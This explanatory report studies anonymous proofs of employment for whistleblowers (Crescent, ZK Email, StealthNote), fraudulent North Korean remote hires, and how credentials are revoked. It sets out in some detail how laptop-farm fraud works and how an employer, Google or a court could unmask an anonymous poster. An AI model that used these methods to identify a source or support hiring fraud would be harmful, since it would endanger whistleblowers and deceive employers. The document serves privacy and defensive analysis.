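In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few details of the cryptographic weaknesses that each had found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't fix them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

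The US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, in two notices. In one, three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in the other, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

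Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. They also have not said whether the findings break any algorithm outright or only weaken the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Online claims that RSA or elliptic curves have been broken are speculation. The companies recommend post-quantum standards as the fix, which suggests but does not confirm that the problem lies in the older public-key methods those standards replace, mainly RSA and elliptic curves.

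The consequences for credentials would depend on which method is affected, and on whether an attacker could turn the weakness into a practical break.

| If attackers could break | They could forge |
|---|---|
| RSA | Sign-in tokens like the paper's sample |
| ECDSA on the P-256 curve | Mobile driving licences like the paper's sample, and employee IDs from Entra Verified ID |
| The curve that Crescent's proofs use | Crescent proofs with no credential behind them |

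Paquin and colleagues argue that an attacker who can break their proof system can also break the issuers' signatures, so everyone would have to replace both anyway. This holds for a quantum computer, which would break everything in all three rows, but a newly found mathematical weakness might affect only one. If it affected elliptic curves but not RSA, an attacker could forge Crescent proofs of employment at Contoso even though Contoso's own tokens remained secure.

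None of these breaks would reveal who made an earlier Crescent proof. They might still expose Alice if she sent the letter over a connection encrypted with an affected method and somebody recorded the traffic. The recording would contain her internet address and perhaps her email account, which the proof was not designed to hide.

For now, the announcement gives the journalist no specific reason to reject a proof from Contoso's staff. If the companies or the government later name RSA or elliptic curves, whether the journalist can trust such a proof will depend on how quickly issuers can replace their keys and how long verifiers keep accepting the old ones. Crescent would also need a new proof system, unless its curve is safe. Paquin and colleagues note that the quantum-resistant alternatives are less well studied and produce proofs of hundreds of kilobytes or more.

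Newer schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk. Anthropic has since published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. Johnson reports that these papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys, but that the weaknesses are not serious enough to stop its use. The companies say the December findings are unrelated to that work.

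## ZK Email and StealthNote: proving a company address without the employer's help

In Crescent's demonstration, Contoso sets up a service to issue the tokens so that its staff can prove where they work. Contoso is unlikely to help an employee who plans to accuse it of falsifying safety tests. But Alice can make a zero-knowledge credential from the signatures her work email account already produces, without asking Contoso.

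ZK Email, a set of open-source tools, works with the signatures on emails. Nozee and StealthNote, two anonymous message boards, work with sign-in tokens.

### What a mail server signs

DKIM helps mail servers spot messages with a forged sender. When Alice sends an email, Contoso's server hashes the body and writes the hash into a new header line. It then hashes that line together with the other main header lines, including the sender, recipient and subject, and signs the result, usually with RSA. Changing a word in the body or in any of those lines breaks the signature. Contoso publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, where the recipient's server looks it up.

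Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, note that the major email providers have signed outgoing mail consistently since about 2017. Alice could forward a signed email to the journalist, who could check the signature, but the email would show her address. The paper, which appeared in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, describes how ZK Email hides everything except the part she wants to reveal. Her computer makes a proof that does the following:

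1. Hash the header lines and check the RSA signature against Contoso's public key.
2. Hash the body and compare the result with the hash in the header. (She can skip this step if she needs only the header.)
3. Find the sender line and reveal the part of the address after the @ sign.

The journalist learns that Alice has an email from somebody at contoso.com.

### Having an email from Contoso

A customer who got a reply from Contoso's help desk also has an email from contoso.com and could make the same proof, so Alice has to prove something more to show that she works there.

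The journalist could give Alice a random code and ask for an email with that code as its subject. Alice sends one from her work account to her private account, and her proof reveals the domain and the subject. A customer posing as an employee would have to get somebody at Contoso to send an email with that subject, or get an automatic reply that copies the subject line of the customer's own email. The bigger problem for Alice is that Contoso may keep copies of outgoing mail. If the code became public, Contoso could search those copies for it and find her.

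She could instead use an email someone else sent her. Londhe and colleagues give the example of a verification email from Twitter (now X), which its recipient can use to prove that they own a Twitter account. If Alice had signed up with her work address, Twitter's server would have signed a message to alice@contoso.com, and she could reveal only the recipient's domain. Contoso's records would show an ordinary email from Twitter, with no connection to her letter. But anyone else with a copy of that email, including the people who run Contoso's mail server, could make the same proof.

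### Finding the right line

In the third step, the proof has to show that the match begins at the start of a header line and has exactly the form of a sender line. Suppose a customer writes "from: <ceo@contoso.com>" in a message to the help desk, and the reply quotes it. The reply has a genuine signature, but a program that searched the whole email for "from:" might name the chief executive as the sender.

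Similar mistakes can occur with sign-in tokens. Londhe and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog that found weaknesses of this kind in zkLogin, which lets people approve blockchain payments by signing in with a service such as Google.

ZK Email's earlier version ran the whole search inside the proof, which made complicated patterns slow to prove. In the new version, Alice's computer searches in the ordinary way and then proves that it found a genuine match. Take the pattern "an *a*, any number of *b*s, then a *c*", which allows three moves:

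- from state 0 to state 1 on reading *a*
- from state 1 back to state 1 on reading *b*
- from state 1 to state 2 on reading *c*

For the text "abbc", the computer finds the path 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The proof checks that the path starts at 0 and ends at 2, that each of its four moves is on the list, and that each move starts where the last one ended. These checks are the same whether "abbc" appears in a short email or a long one. The text "abxc" has no path because no move on the list reads an *x*.

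A sender line needs a longer list of moves, some of which are marked to make the character public. The journalist sees alice@contoso.com if the marks cover the whole address, or just contoso.com if they cover only the part after the @ sign.

### How long a proof takes

Londhe and colleagues tested two versions, each with a different proof system, on a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip. Crescent uses the Groth16 proof system.

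| | Groth16 | UltraHonk |
|---|---|---|
| Making a proof | 6.9–33.0 seconds | 3.8–15.1 seconds |
| Checking a proof | 0.19 seconds | 1.7–5.8 seconds |
| Size of proof | 805 bytes | 14,080 bytes |
| One-off setup for each kind of statement | Yes | No |

The paper's introduction reports proofs in as little as 3.8 seconds and checks in about 200 milliseconds, but neither version achieves both. The new version is two to six times faster than the old one, but only at matching patterns, which the team measured on 64-byte texts. Most of the work in a complete proof is hashing, so the total time still grows with the size of the email.

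The difference between 0.2 and 5.8 seconds hardly matters to a journalist checking one letter, but it matters more on a blockchain, where users pay for each check.

### What ZK Email guarantees

Londhe and colleagues prove that their design is unforgeable. Even an attacker who can get Contoso's server to sign any number of emails can't make an accepted proof that reveals, say, a subject line that none of those emails had. They assume that the underlying proof system stays sound when an attacker can request signatures. They conjecture that this holds for Groth16 and UltraHonk but do not prove it.

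They also prove anonymity. If Alice and Bob each reveal only "contoso.com", nobody can tell from the proofs who made which one. This holds even if an attacker chose the emails, so a complete archive of Contoso's mail would not help the company identify Alice from her proof.

However, a service may also ask for a code that stops people from using the same email twice. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, ZK Email's standard code is a hash of the email's signature. This code has the same weakness as one hashed from a passport's signed data. If Contoso kept copies of the emails it signed, it could work out which one Alice's code came from. Londhe and colleagues warn of a similar risk from the server that receives an email.

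The security argument also assumes mail servers are honest. Contoso's server holds the signing key, so it can sign a message in the name of any employee, real or invented. Email users already trust their provider not to do this, but here the company running the server may have a reason to discredit the source.

The journalist also needs Contoso's genuine public key. Few domains use DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS answers, so someone who could tamper with the journalist's lookup could substitute their own key and pose as anyone at Contoso. ZK Email currently avoids this by storing known keys in a public program on a blockchain. Domains replace their keys every 6 to 24 months, so someone has to keep the stored keys up to date.

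Some researchers have proposed that domains publish their old private keys after replacing them, so that a thief can't prove stolen emails are authentic. If Contoso did this, anyone could write an email today, date it to last March and give it a valid signature. Alice's proof from March would then need an independent timestamp, as an old Crescent proof might.

### Nozee's borrowed login

Blind, a message board for technology workers, sends a code to each new member's work email address, so its server learns the address. *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) describes a board that uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of the code.

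A Nozee user logged in to ChatGPT with a work Google account. OpenAI's sign-in service issued a token containing the user's email address, and a browser extension copied the token. The browser downloaded about 600 megabytes of setup data and took around 40 seconds to make a proof that the token was genuine and contained an address at, say, contoso.com. Nozee's server checked the proof and let the user post under the company's name.

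The proof did not include the text of the post. A dishonest server could therefore have attached Alice's proof to words she never wrote, and readers could not have detected the switch.

Nozee was a student prototype, and Guo and Chung acknowledge some of its weaknesses. The team ran Groth16's one-off setup alone, so users had to trust the team not to forge proofs. The extension also passed the token to Nozee's page by putting it in the web address. Browsers normally send that part of an address to the site's server, so unless the team prevented this, the server may have received the email address that the proof was meant to hide.

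### One post on StealthNote

StealthNote drew on Nozee but gets its token directly from Google. Its developer says it works with accounts from Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations (saleel, 2024, *StealthNote*). Alice therefore can't use it if Contoso has its accounts with Microsoft.

StealthNote uses a temporary signing key to tie a post to a token, although accounts differ. The account by mempirate (2025), who links to the code that makes the proof, describes a temporary public key. BlocSoc-iitr's *Stealthnote Mobile*, the documentation of a phone version, also describes a temporary key, which the app hashes before sending it to Google. This description should also apply to the website, because the phone version's developers, Mopro, kept StealthNote's original proof code and server logic. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, an article for the blockchain company Aztec, writes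 that the token contains a hash of the message, which is probably a simplification.

A post by Alice goes through these steps:

1. Her browser creates a temporary key pair. In small numbers, the private key might be 6 and the public key 2^6, which is 18 modulo 23.
2. The browser sends her to Google's sign-in page, along with a hash of the public key. It puts the hash in the token's nonce field.
3. Alice signs in with her work account. Google returns a token that contains her name, her email address and the nonce, all under Google's signature.
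4. Her browser makes a proof that Google signed the token, that the email address ends in contoso.com and that the nonce is the hash of 18. The proof reveals the domain and the temporary key, but not her name or username.
5. StealthNote's server checks the proof, confirms that the public key used in it is Google's, and records that key 18 belongs to somebody at contoso.com.
6. Alice writes her post, and her browser signs it with the temporary private key.
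7. The server checks that signature and publishes the post under Contoso's name. Any reader can press a button to check the proof again.

Mopro measured proving times of 37.3 seconds in a browser and 2.6 seconds in the app on an iPhone 16 Pro. Alice makes the proof once and can then sign further posts almost instantly. If the token contained a hash of the message, she would have to sign in to Google and make a new proof for every post.

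The temporary key also links her posts, because anyone who checks the proofs can see that key 18 signed all of them. She uses the same key to like other people's posts and to read a private chat for her company, so the server can connect those actions too.

Similar proofs from Google tokens are now used outside message boards. Stellar (2026) describes Zarf, which lets people use a Google account to claim blockchain tokens privately.

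### What Google, StealthNote and Contoso can see

In step 2, Google receives the nonce, Alice's account and the name of the website she is signing in to. If the nonce is just the hash of her temporary key, 18, Google can identify her by reading the key from the published post, hashing it and searching its sign-in records for the result. The zero-knowledge proof can't prevent this, because Google already has the nonce and her name.

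The remedy is to hash the key together with a secret random number, as with the salts on a driving licence. The proof then shows that the nonce matches the key without revealing the random number, so Google has nothing to search for. mempirate notes that zkLogin does this to hide the key from Google. Aptos Labs' *@aptos-labs/ts-sdk*, a toolkit for blockchain apps, adds a similar number, called a blinder. BlocSoc-iitr mentions only a hash of the key, so someone in Alice's position should check the code for a secret number before posting.

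Even with one, Google could identify her by timing if nobody else from Contoso signed in shortly before her key appeared on the board. Contoso could use timing in the same way with Crescent.

StealthNote's server receives the proof, the temporary key, her posts and the internet address she connects from. It doesn't need her token, but the website supplies the program that handles the token in her browser. A dishonest operator, or somebody who broke into the site, could change that program to send the token to the server.

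Contoso manages her account, though it isn't part of the exchange. Google Workspace lets administrators block outside apps and see a log of the ones staff connect to their accounts. Contoso may also be able to see which websites she visits if she uses a company laptop.

| | What they have | Could they match a post to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Her account, the time she signed in and the nonce | Yes, if the nonce has no secret number. Otherwise, perhaps by timing |
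| StealthNote | The domain, her temporary key, her posts and her internet address | Not from the proof, but perhaps from the internet address |
| Contoso | The published post and a list of staff who used the app | Perhaps, by elimination |

They could also combine what they know. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Google Docs locks out writer* notes that Google can see what people do in Workspace and must hand over data in response to a valid legal request. If the nonce has no secret number, one such request could be enough to identify her.

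### What a company address shows about employment

Alice's proof shows that somebody could sign in to an account at contoso.com, or had a signed email connected with one. That person may not be an employee, because contractors, interns and temporary staff often have company addresses. *Today's ring signatures and related tools* describes StealthNote as open to an organisation's "employees or members", and at a university the members include thousands of students. Shared mailboxes and software may also have accounts.

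None of this matters much if the journalist only wants to know that the source has inside access. A contractor who ran the safety tests may be a better source than an employee in marketing. It matters more if the source claims a particular job, because the proof does not cover job titles.

Former staff may also keep a usable account for longer than Contoso realises. Google lets people open a personal account with any address where they can receive mail, including a work address. Contoso doesn't manage these accounts, so they may still work after the company closes the owner's mailbox. Google's tokens have a separate field for the organisation that manages an account, but according to mempirate, StealthNote's proof takes the domain from the email address. A proof that checked the organisation field would exclude personal accounts.

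An administrator at Contoso can create an account for a person who doesn't exist, or reset Alice's password and sign in as her. A company that wanted to bury a true allegation could open 50 fake accounts and post a denial from each. Every denial would have a valid proof, and readers could not tell them from the denials of 50 real employees.

An outsider could also register a similar domain, such as contoso-engineering.com, for a few dollars and set up Google Workspace on it. The resulting proof would be valid, so the journalist has to check that the domain belongs to the real Contoso. Still, the food delivery hoaxer would have found it much harder to sign in to an account at uber.com than to generate a picture of a badge.

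### From 4,000 people to three

Suppose Contoso has 4,000 staff. If Alice proves only that she has a company address, her anonymity set is up to 4,000 people. If she also proves her citizenship, and 3% of the staff share it, the set shrinks to 4,000 × 0.03 = 120. On Openbands, an anonymous message board, members prove their company with a Google token and their nationality with a passport, and a community can require both.

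The time and content of her post also narrow down who she is, and no proof can hide them. Suppose she posts when only a quarter of the 120 would be awake and off duty, which leaves 30 people. If she writes about valve tests, which perhaps one in ten of those 30 would know about, only 3 remain.

This multiplication assumes that the facts are unrelated. If most of the 120 work at the plant that tests the valves, the subject of the post rules out few of them, and Alice is safer than the calculation suggests. If she is the only one of the 120 who works there, her citizenship and the subject of her post are enough to identify her.

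Writing style changes the odds among the three remaining suspects. Suppose Contoso compares the post with their old emails and finds the style 20 times as likely if Alice wrote it as if either of the others did. If the three were equally suspect before, the probability that she wrote it is now 20 out of 22, or about 91%, which leaves about a 9% chance that Contoso would be blaming an innocent colleague. The comparison will also pick out one of the three if the real author wasn't among them, perhaps because she scheduled the post to go out while she was asleep.

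Several posts under one temporary key are riskier than one. If Alice mentions a school run on Monday and a trip to Oslo on Thursday, Contoso can look for one employee who fits both. Posting an exact salary is also risky, because only one person in the company may earn that amount. mempirate describes an earlier use of Openbands in which people posted their pay and verified it with ZK Email.

Using the app may itself be the most damaging clue. Guo and Chung point out that the true anonymity set contains only colleagues who get their tokens from the same source. If 40 of Contoso's 4,000 staff have signed in to StealthNote, a Contoso administrator can start from the 40 names in the log. Three per cent of 40 is 1.2, so the citizenship proof might identify Alice before anyone considers the valves.

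She can avoid some of this by leaving out her citizenship unless the journalist needs it, signing in from her own phone, and waiting several days before posting, if her temporary key lasts that long. A language model could rewrite the post to disguise her style, but if she used an online chatbot, its provider would also receive the text. She is safest if hundreds of her colleagues already use the board for everyday complaints, because her name in the log would then be weak evidence that she wrote the post, but she can't arrange that by herself.

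### Small firms and whistleblowers

In a firm of 12 people, proving a company address leaves at most 12 suspects, and perhaps only two of them know about the safety tests. The owner may also manage the email accounts and could check everyone's sign-in records in a few minutes. A whistleblower there would probably do better to provide documents the journalist can check without proof of employment.

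A proof could in principle cover a longer list of companies and show, for example, that the sender has an address at one of 50 valve manufacturers. This would work much like a ring signature, with companies in place of people. Such a proof might help someone writing about bad practice across the industry, but it would be less useful for an accusation against a particular firm, because the sender might work for a competitor.

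For someone in a large company, this kind of proof helps with a problem that Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes. A journalist has to learn enough about a whistleblower to trust the complaint, but a court may later order the journalist to reveal the source. If Alice proves her employer without giving her name, the journalist has no name to reveal. But the journalist still has her proof, which contains the temporary key. If Alice made the proof the way StealthNote does and the nonce has no secret number, a court could order the journalist to hand over the key and Google to find the matching account.

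## Fraudulent remote hires: when an employer vouches for a false identity

A proof of employment is only as reliable as the checks the employer made when it hired the person. Over the past few years, hundreds of US companies have unknowingly hired North Korean programmers who applied under other people's names. These workers had real jobs and company accounts, which are all that a system like StealthNote requires, though the court cases about these hires did not involve zero-knowledge credentials.

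### A hundred companies and eighty stolen identities

In April 2026 a US court sentenced two New Jersey men to prison, Kejia Wang for nine years and Zhenxing Wang for seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024.

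Each company mailed a laptop to what it thought was the new employee's home. The address belonged to one of the group's American helpers, who connected the laptop to a device that let the real worker control it from abroad. The company saw somebody working over an American internet connection. The helpers kept hundreds of these laptops in their homes, an arrangement known as a laptop farm.

The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage. The Wangs and four other helpers received nearly $700,000. One worker also accessed export-controlled military data at a Californian defence contractor. In October 2024 federal agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The department has not said in its announcements what first led them there.

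In an earlier, larger scheme, Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies and bring in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Agents found more than 90 laptops at her home, with notes linking each one to a company and a false identity.

Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that prosecutors brought the latest charges in October 2026, accusing two more Americans of helping workers earn over $3 million from about 70 companies. Agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas the month before and seized 187 devices. The three cases total about $25 million over several years. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts North Korea's worldwide income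 from such work at nearly $800 million in 2024, so the court cases probably cover only a small part of the fraud.

### AI and paid stand-ins

The North Korean workers use AI to fabricate work and disguise their faces, according to Fortune. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that the security firm Nisos had infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which other governments joined, lists video that looks altered or artificially generated as a warning sign, but does not list cloned voices. It adds that language models can write convincing profiles and messages for applicants with a poor command of the language.

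The schemes use paid helpers as well as AI. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes a growing use of these helpers, partly in response to better detection. Americans appear on camera, attend interviews and help to verify false identities. Freelancers in South Asia and West Africa fill in job applications by hand, and some do the job itself for a fraction of the salary.

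### A true proof with a false name behind it

Suppose a North Korean worker joins Contoso as Daniel Reed, a real man in Ohio who knows nothing about it. Contoso creates an account for "Daniel", and the worker uses it to prove to a journalist that he works at Contoso. The signature is genuine and the account is active, so the proof verifies, as will every later proof he makes while the credential lasts.

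The statement in the proof is true, because Contoso did hire this man and does pay him. Only his name is false, and the proof hides it. If he had to reveal the name, the journalist could look up the real Daniel Reed and call him in Ohio.

How much this matters depends on what the journalist wants to know. The worker may have seen the safety tests, and his tip may be accurate. But if the journalist also asks for nationality, and the proof takes it from Contoso's personnel file, the answer will be wrong. The proof may also represent several people, because these workers often operate in teams and share an account. If a court forces Contoso to name the source, it will name the man in Ohio whose identity the worker used. Chapman's scheme left more than 70 Americans with false tax liabilities, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated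 $17 Million*.

A valid credential could also help other impostors get hired. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) describes an investigation by the broadcaster CBC into four programmers who worked for the British Columbia government between 2023 and 2025. The first, "Kevin Zhang", recommended the other three as former colleagues. A cryptographic proof that they had all worked at the same company would have made his recommendation more persuasive.

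A staffing firm had supplied all four, and the ministry where Zhang worked later told CBC it could find no employee of that name. An organisation that gives accounts to agency staff may be vouching for people who are not in its personnel files.

### Why matching the names doesn't help

Crescent's name-matching proof shows that a work token and a driving licence contain the same name. This is useful if the two names come from separate sources. But an employer usually takes the name from the identity documents the recruit shows when hired, so a match may confirm only that the employer copied it correctly.

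Suppose the employer's check misses one false identity in 20, and the licence check also misses one in 20. If the checks fail independently, one false identity in 400 gets past both. But if both depend on the same stolen identity, anyone who passes the first will pass the second, and the rate stays at one in 20.

The match does stop cruder frauds. A photograph of a doctored licence may satisfy a recruiter, but it has no state signature, so nobody can make a proof from it. The worker needs a genuine digital licence or passport in Daniel's name. He might steal one or persuade a state to issue one to his own phone, but the simplest way is to pay the owner of one.

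Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland, who had no degree and no experience in software development, lent his own identity. In March 2023 he showed his driving licence and US passport in a video interview for a job that required American citizenship, according to the Justice Department. TechNadu's *Maryland Man with FAA Contractor Laptop Sentenced for Brokering Access* reports that the company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved a government identity card for him. Investigators believe the person in China who coordinated the scheme is North Korean. Thirteen companies paid more than $970,000 in salary for work under Vong's name, according to The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme*.

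Vong's documents were genuine, so his work token and his licence would have matched. Device binding doesn't prevent this kind of lending either.

Government databases have the same weakness. E-Verify, the US system for checking that recruits may work, compares their details with official records, and details stolen from a real person can match. The FBI suggests that people lock their own E-Verify records so that others can't use them to get a job. A lock would protect Daniel, but somebody like Vong has no reason to use one.

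### Employers that exist only on paper

The Wangs also created three companies, Hopana Tech LLC, Tony WKJ LLC and Independent Lab LLC, to make the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. The companies had bank accounts and websites but no employees or operations. According to the Justice Department, Erick Prince's company Taggcar contracted to supply "certified" IT workers to US firms, although he knew the workers were abroad and using false identities.

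A company like Hopana Tech could buy a domain and open accounts for 50 invented staff, each with a valid proof of employment. The false Daniel has a real job at Contoso, but these employees' jobs are invented along with their identities.

This mainly threatens verifiers that accept any employer, such as a forum for working engineers or a recruiter checking somebody's last job. A journalist who wants proof of employment at Contoso faces little risk, because Hopana Tech can't sign credentials for Contoso.

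### Choosing which employers to trust

To check passports, a verifier needs the keys of fewer than 200 states, which are available in published lists. There are millions of employers, and no comparable list covers them all, so in practice the verifier decides which employers to trust or leaves that choice to whoever wrote the software.

Checking an employer against a company register mainly shows that the company legally exists. All three of the Wangs' shell companies were LLCs, which people create by filing papers with a US state, so they would probably have passed a register check. A register also may not list the company's web domain or signing key, and the verifier needs one of these to connect the entry to a proof. Registers can also have security problems. The four programmers in British Columbia were working on the province's business registry platform, though that is not evidence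 that they tampered with it.

Domain names are more convenient because email signatures and sign-in tokens already contain them. They work well if the verifier knows the employer's real domain from another source. For an unfamiliar employer, a domain shows only that somebody registered it. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 17 domains used in the Wangs' scheme, and said front companies and fake websites had helped make the workers look genuine.

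With an accredited issuer list, an auditor examines each issuer and a public body or industry group publishes the approved keys. EU countries already keep such lists for companies that provide electronic signatures. A list like this would keep out most companies that exist only on paper, but audits cost money, and whoever runs the list controls which employers' staff can prove where they work.

| | What it confirms | How a paper company could pass | Who may be left out |
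|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | The company legally exists | File the forms and pay a fee | Public bodies and sole traders |
| Domain name | Somebody controls the web address | Buy a domain | Firms that use free email accounts |
| Accredited issuer list | An auditor has examined the issuer | Deceive the auditor | Small firms that can't afford an audit |

A tax office could also vouch for employers, since it knows which ones report wages. That would expose a company with no payroll but not the false Daniel, because Chapman's scheme reported much of its workers' income to the tax authorities under the stolen names. Accreditation has the same limit, as many of the companies that hired the Wangs' workers were in the Fortune 500 and would presumably have been on any list of accredited employers.

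### Meeting in person

The best place to stop a false Daniel is therefore at hiring. In a July 2025 alert, the FBI advised companies to require drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. Accomplices had already found a way around this in a case covering 2019 to 2022, when two Americans took drug tests for overseas workers. The FBI also described stand-ins who meet employers face to face in the July alert, and added in an October 2026 notice that accomplices now give fingerprints too.

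A meeting shows that someone matching the documents exists, but somebody else may do the work. Requiring a meeting does force the worker to find a local accomplice willing to risk prison, though some accomplices accept little money. Of the three men who lent their identities in that case, one, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, but the other two earned only $3,450 and $4,500.

The employer pays for travel and staff time, and loses some of the benefit of hiring remotely. It may also collect fingerprints, which an employee can't replace if they leak, and medical information from the drug test. A photograph taken at the meeting is less intrusive and probably more useful, because managers can compare it with the person on later calls.

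### Reading the chip and checking the face

A recruit could instead scan a passport chip with a phone and take a live selfie to compare with the photograph stored on the chip. This would have stopped some crude forgeries, because an edited photograph of a document would not pass a chip scan. For example, investigators at the security firm Huntress found that two employees of one company had submitted photographs of the same Chinese identity card, with different details but identical damage on the back, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026).

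The real Vong would have passed because the face and passport were both his. However, his employer had screenshots from two interviews that the authorities believe show different people, according to Fortune. A face check at both interviews might have caught the substitution.

The check must also confirm that the video is live. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a separate fraud in which hackers play old webcam recordings of real people in fake video meetings, so that targets think they are talking to someone they know. The hackers have stolen more than $400 million in 18 months.

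Checking a recruit's passport chip with software and a phone costs less than a flight, but the employer needs another procedure for recruits who have no passport or whose phone can't read the chip. The check processes a face image and everything printed on the photo page. An employer could keep only the result, but would then have no enrolled photograph for later comparisons.

### Checking again after hiring

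Huntress detected some suspected fraudulent workers after they had been hired. In one case, it examined six months of sign-in records for three accounts. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. It is also 9 a.m. in Tokyo and Seoul, so the hour alone is weak evidence. The investigators also had evidence from suspicious internet connections and doubtful identity documents.

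The FBI recommends combining many weak signals in this way, but warns of an unusually high risk of false alarms. Suppose four of Contoso's 4,000 staff are impostors, and its check catches three of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other staff. Then 40 of the 43 people it flags will be honest. Somebody has to investigate each case, and a careless investigation could get an innocent person fired.

This remedy collects the most data, because the employer must record when, where and on which device each employee works. Contoso could use the same records to look for Alice after her letter appeared. The records make the employer's vouching more reliable, but they also make it harder for an honest employee to stay anonymous.

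Zorz (2026) reports that suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies, some of which had sensitive files open to any new account. An employer could wait to issue credentials and grant file access until it had finished its checks.

### Making issuers liable

Employers already face some liability. The Treasury Department can fine a company for breaking sanctions under strict liability, even if the company did not know whom it was paying. In *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), Fisch, Junck and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also warn of possible criminal liability. The companies deceived in the Wangs' scheme lost an average of roughly $30,000 each. These were good reasons to check recruits carefully, but the companies still hired the workers, so it is doubtful that a further penalty would achieve much.

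The existing penalties are also for paying the worker, so a verifier who relied on a false credential would need a separate right to compensation from the employer that issued it. Such a right would be hard to justify for ZK Email or StealthNote, which use signatures that Contoso made for other purposes. It would make more sense for credentials that an employer issues for outsiders to rely on.

Even then, some employers would issue no credentials. Others would want to know which employee had caused a claim. Unlinkability prevents them from finding out, so they might insist on something like a group signature, which lets an authority identify the signer. They would also have a reason to keep passport copies and interview recordings for years, in case they had to show a court that they had checked the employee's identity.

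## Leaving a job: withdrawing a credential without tracking its holder

When an employee leaves, Contoso needs a way to revoke their credential. If everyone who received a proof asked Contoso whether the credential behind it was still valid, Contoso would learn where Alice had used hers.

*Advancing Privacy with Zero-Knowledge Proof Credentials* (Buchner, 2020), a post on Microsoft's security blog, gives the example of somebody who applies for a new job while still employed. The new company wants to confirm that the applicant has the current job. If the two companies are competitors, a status check that alerts the current employer could cause trouble for the applicant. If a newspaper made the same check on Alice, Contoso would learn that she was in touch with the newspaper, possibly before it published anything.

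Buchner also wants status checks to work without the holder's help. A networking site that shows "works at Contoso" on Alice's profile has to detect when this stops being true, and she may be offline when it checks.

### Credentials that expire quickly

Contoso could issue credentials that last 30 days and renew them for as long as each person works there. The journalist then needs to know only that Alice's credential has not expired, and can check this without contacting Contoso. Crescent lets Alice prove that the credential is unexpired without revealing the exact expiry date.

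Former staff can use their credentials until those credentials expire. Suppose 2,000 of Contoso's 40,000 staff leave each year, about 5.5 a day. If credentials last 30 days and Contoso spreads renewals evenly over time, a leaver's credential has 15 days left on average, so about 82 former staff have a valid one at any moment (2,000 ÷ 365 × 15). With one-day credentials, the figure is about 3. If Contoso renewed all the 30-day credentials on the same day, the number would climb from zero to about 164 before the next renewal.

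Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002), in *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials*, objected to daily certificates because they require too much computation and data transfer, and because an organisation can't revoke one partway through the day. The computation is now much faster. Vakarjuk and Pankova (2026), in *PRETTINESS*, measured less than a millisecond for an RSA signature on a laptop, so Contoso could sign a day's 40,000 credentials in under 40 seconds. Holders would have more to do, because Alice would have to repeat Crescent's first step, which took 19 seconds on a workstation, for every new token.

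Her phone should also collect each credential on a fixed schedule, so that the timing doesn't give her away.

### A public list with one bit per credential

Contoso could instead number its credentials and publish a string of bits, one per credential, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. If Alice has credential 17,204, Contoso changes bit 17,204 to 1 when she leaves. A list for 40,000 credentials takes only 5 kilobytes, so the newspaper can download all of it. Contoso then sees that the newspaper fetched the list but not which entry it checked. If the newspaper asked for just one entry, the request would identify Alice.

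Even if the newspaper downloads the whole list, it has to know which bit to read, so Alice's position on the list identifies her like a serial number. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) points out that two services can link a person's visits if both receive the same list name and position. Contoso could also recognise Alice's position, because it assigned the positions.

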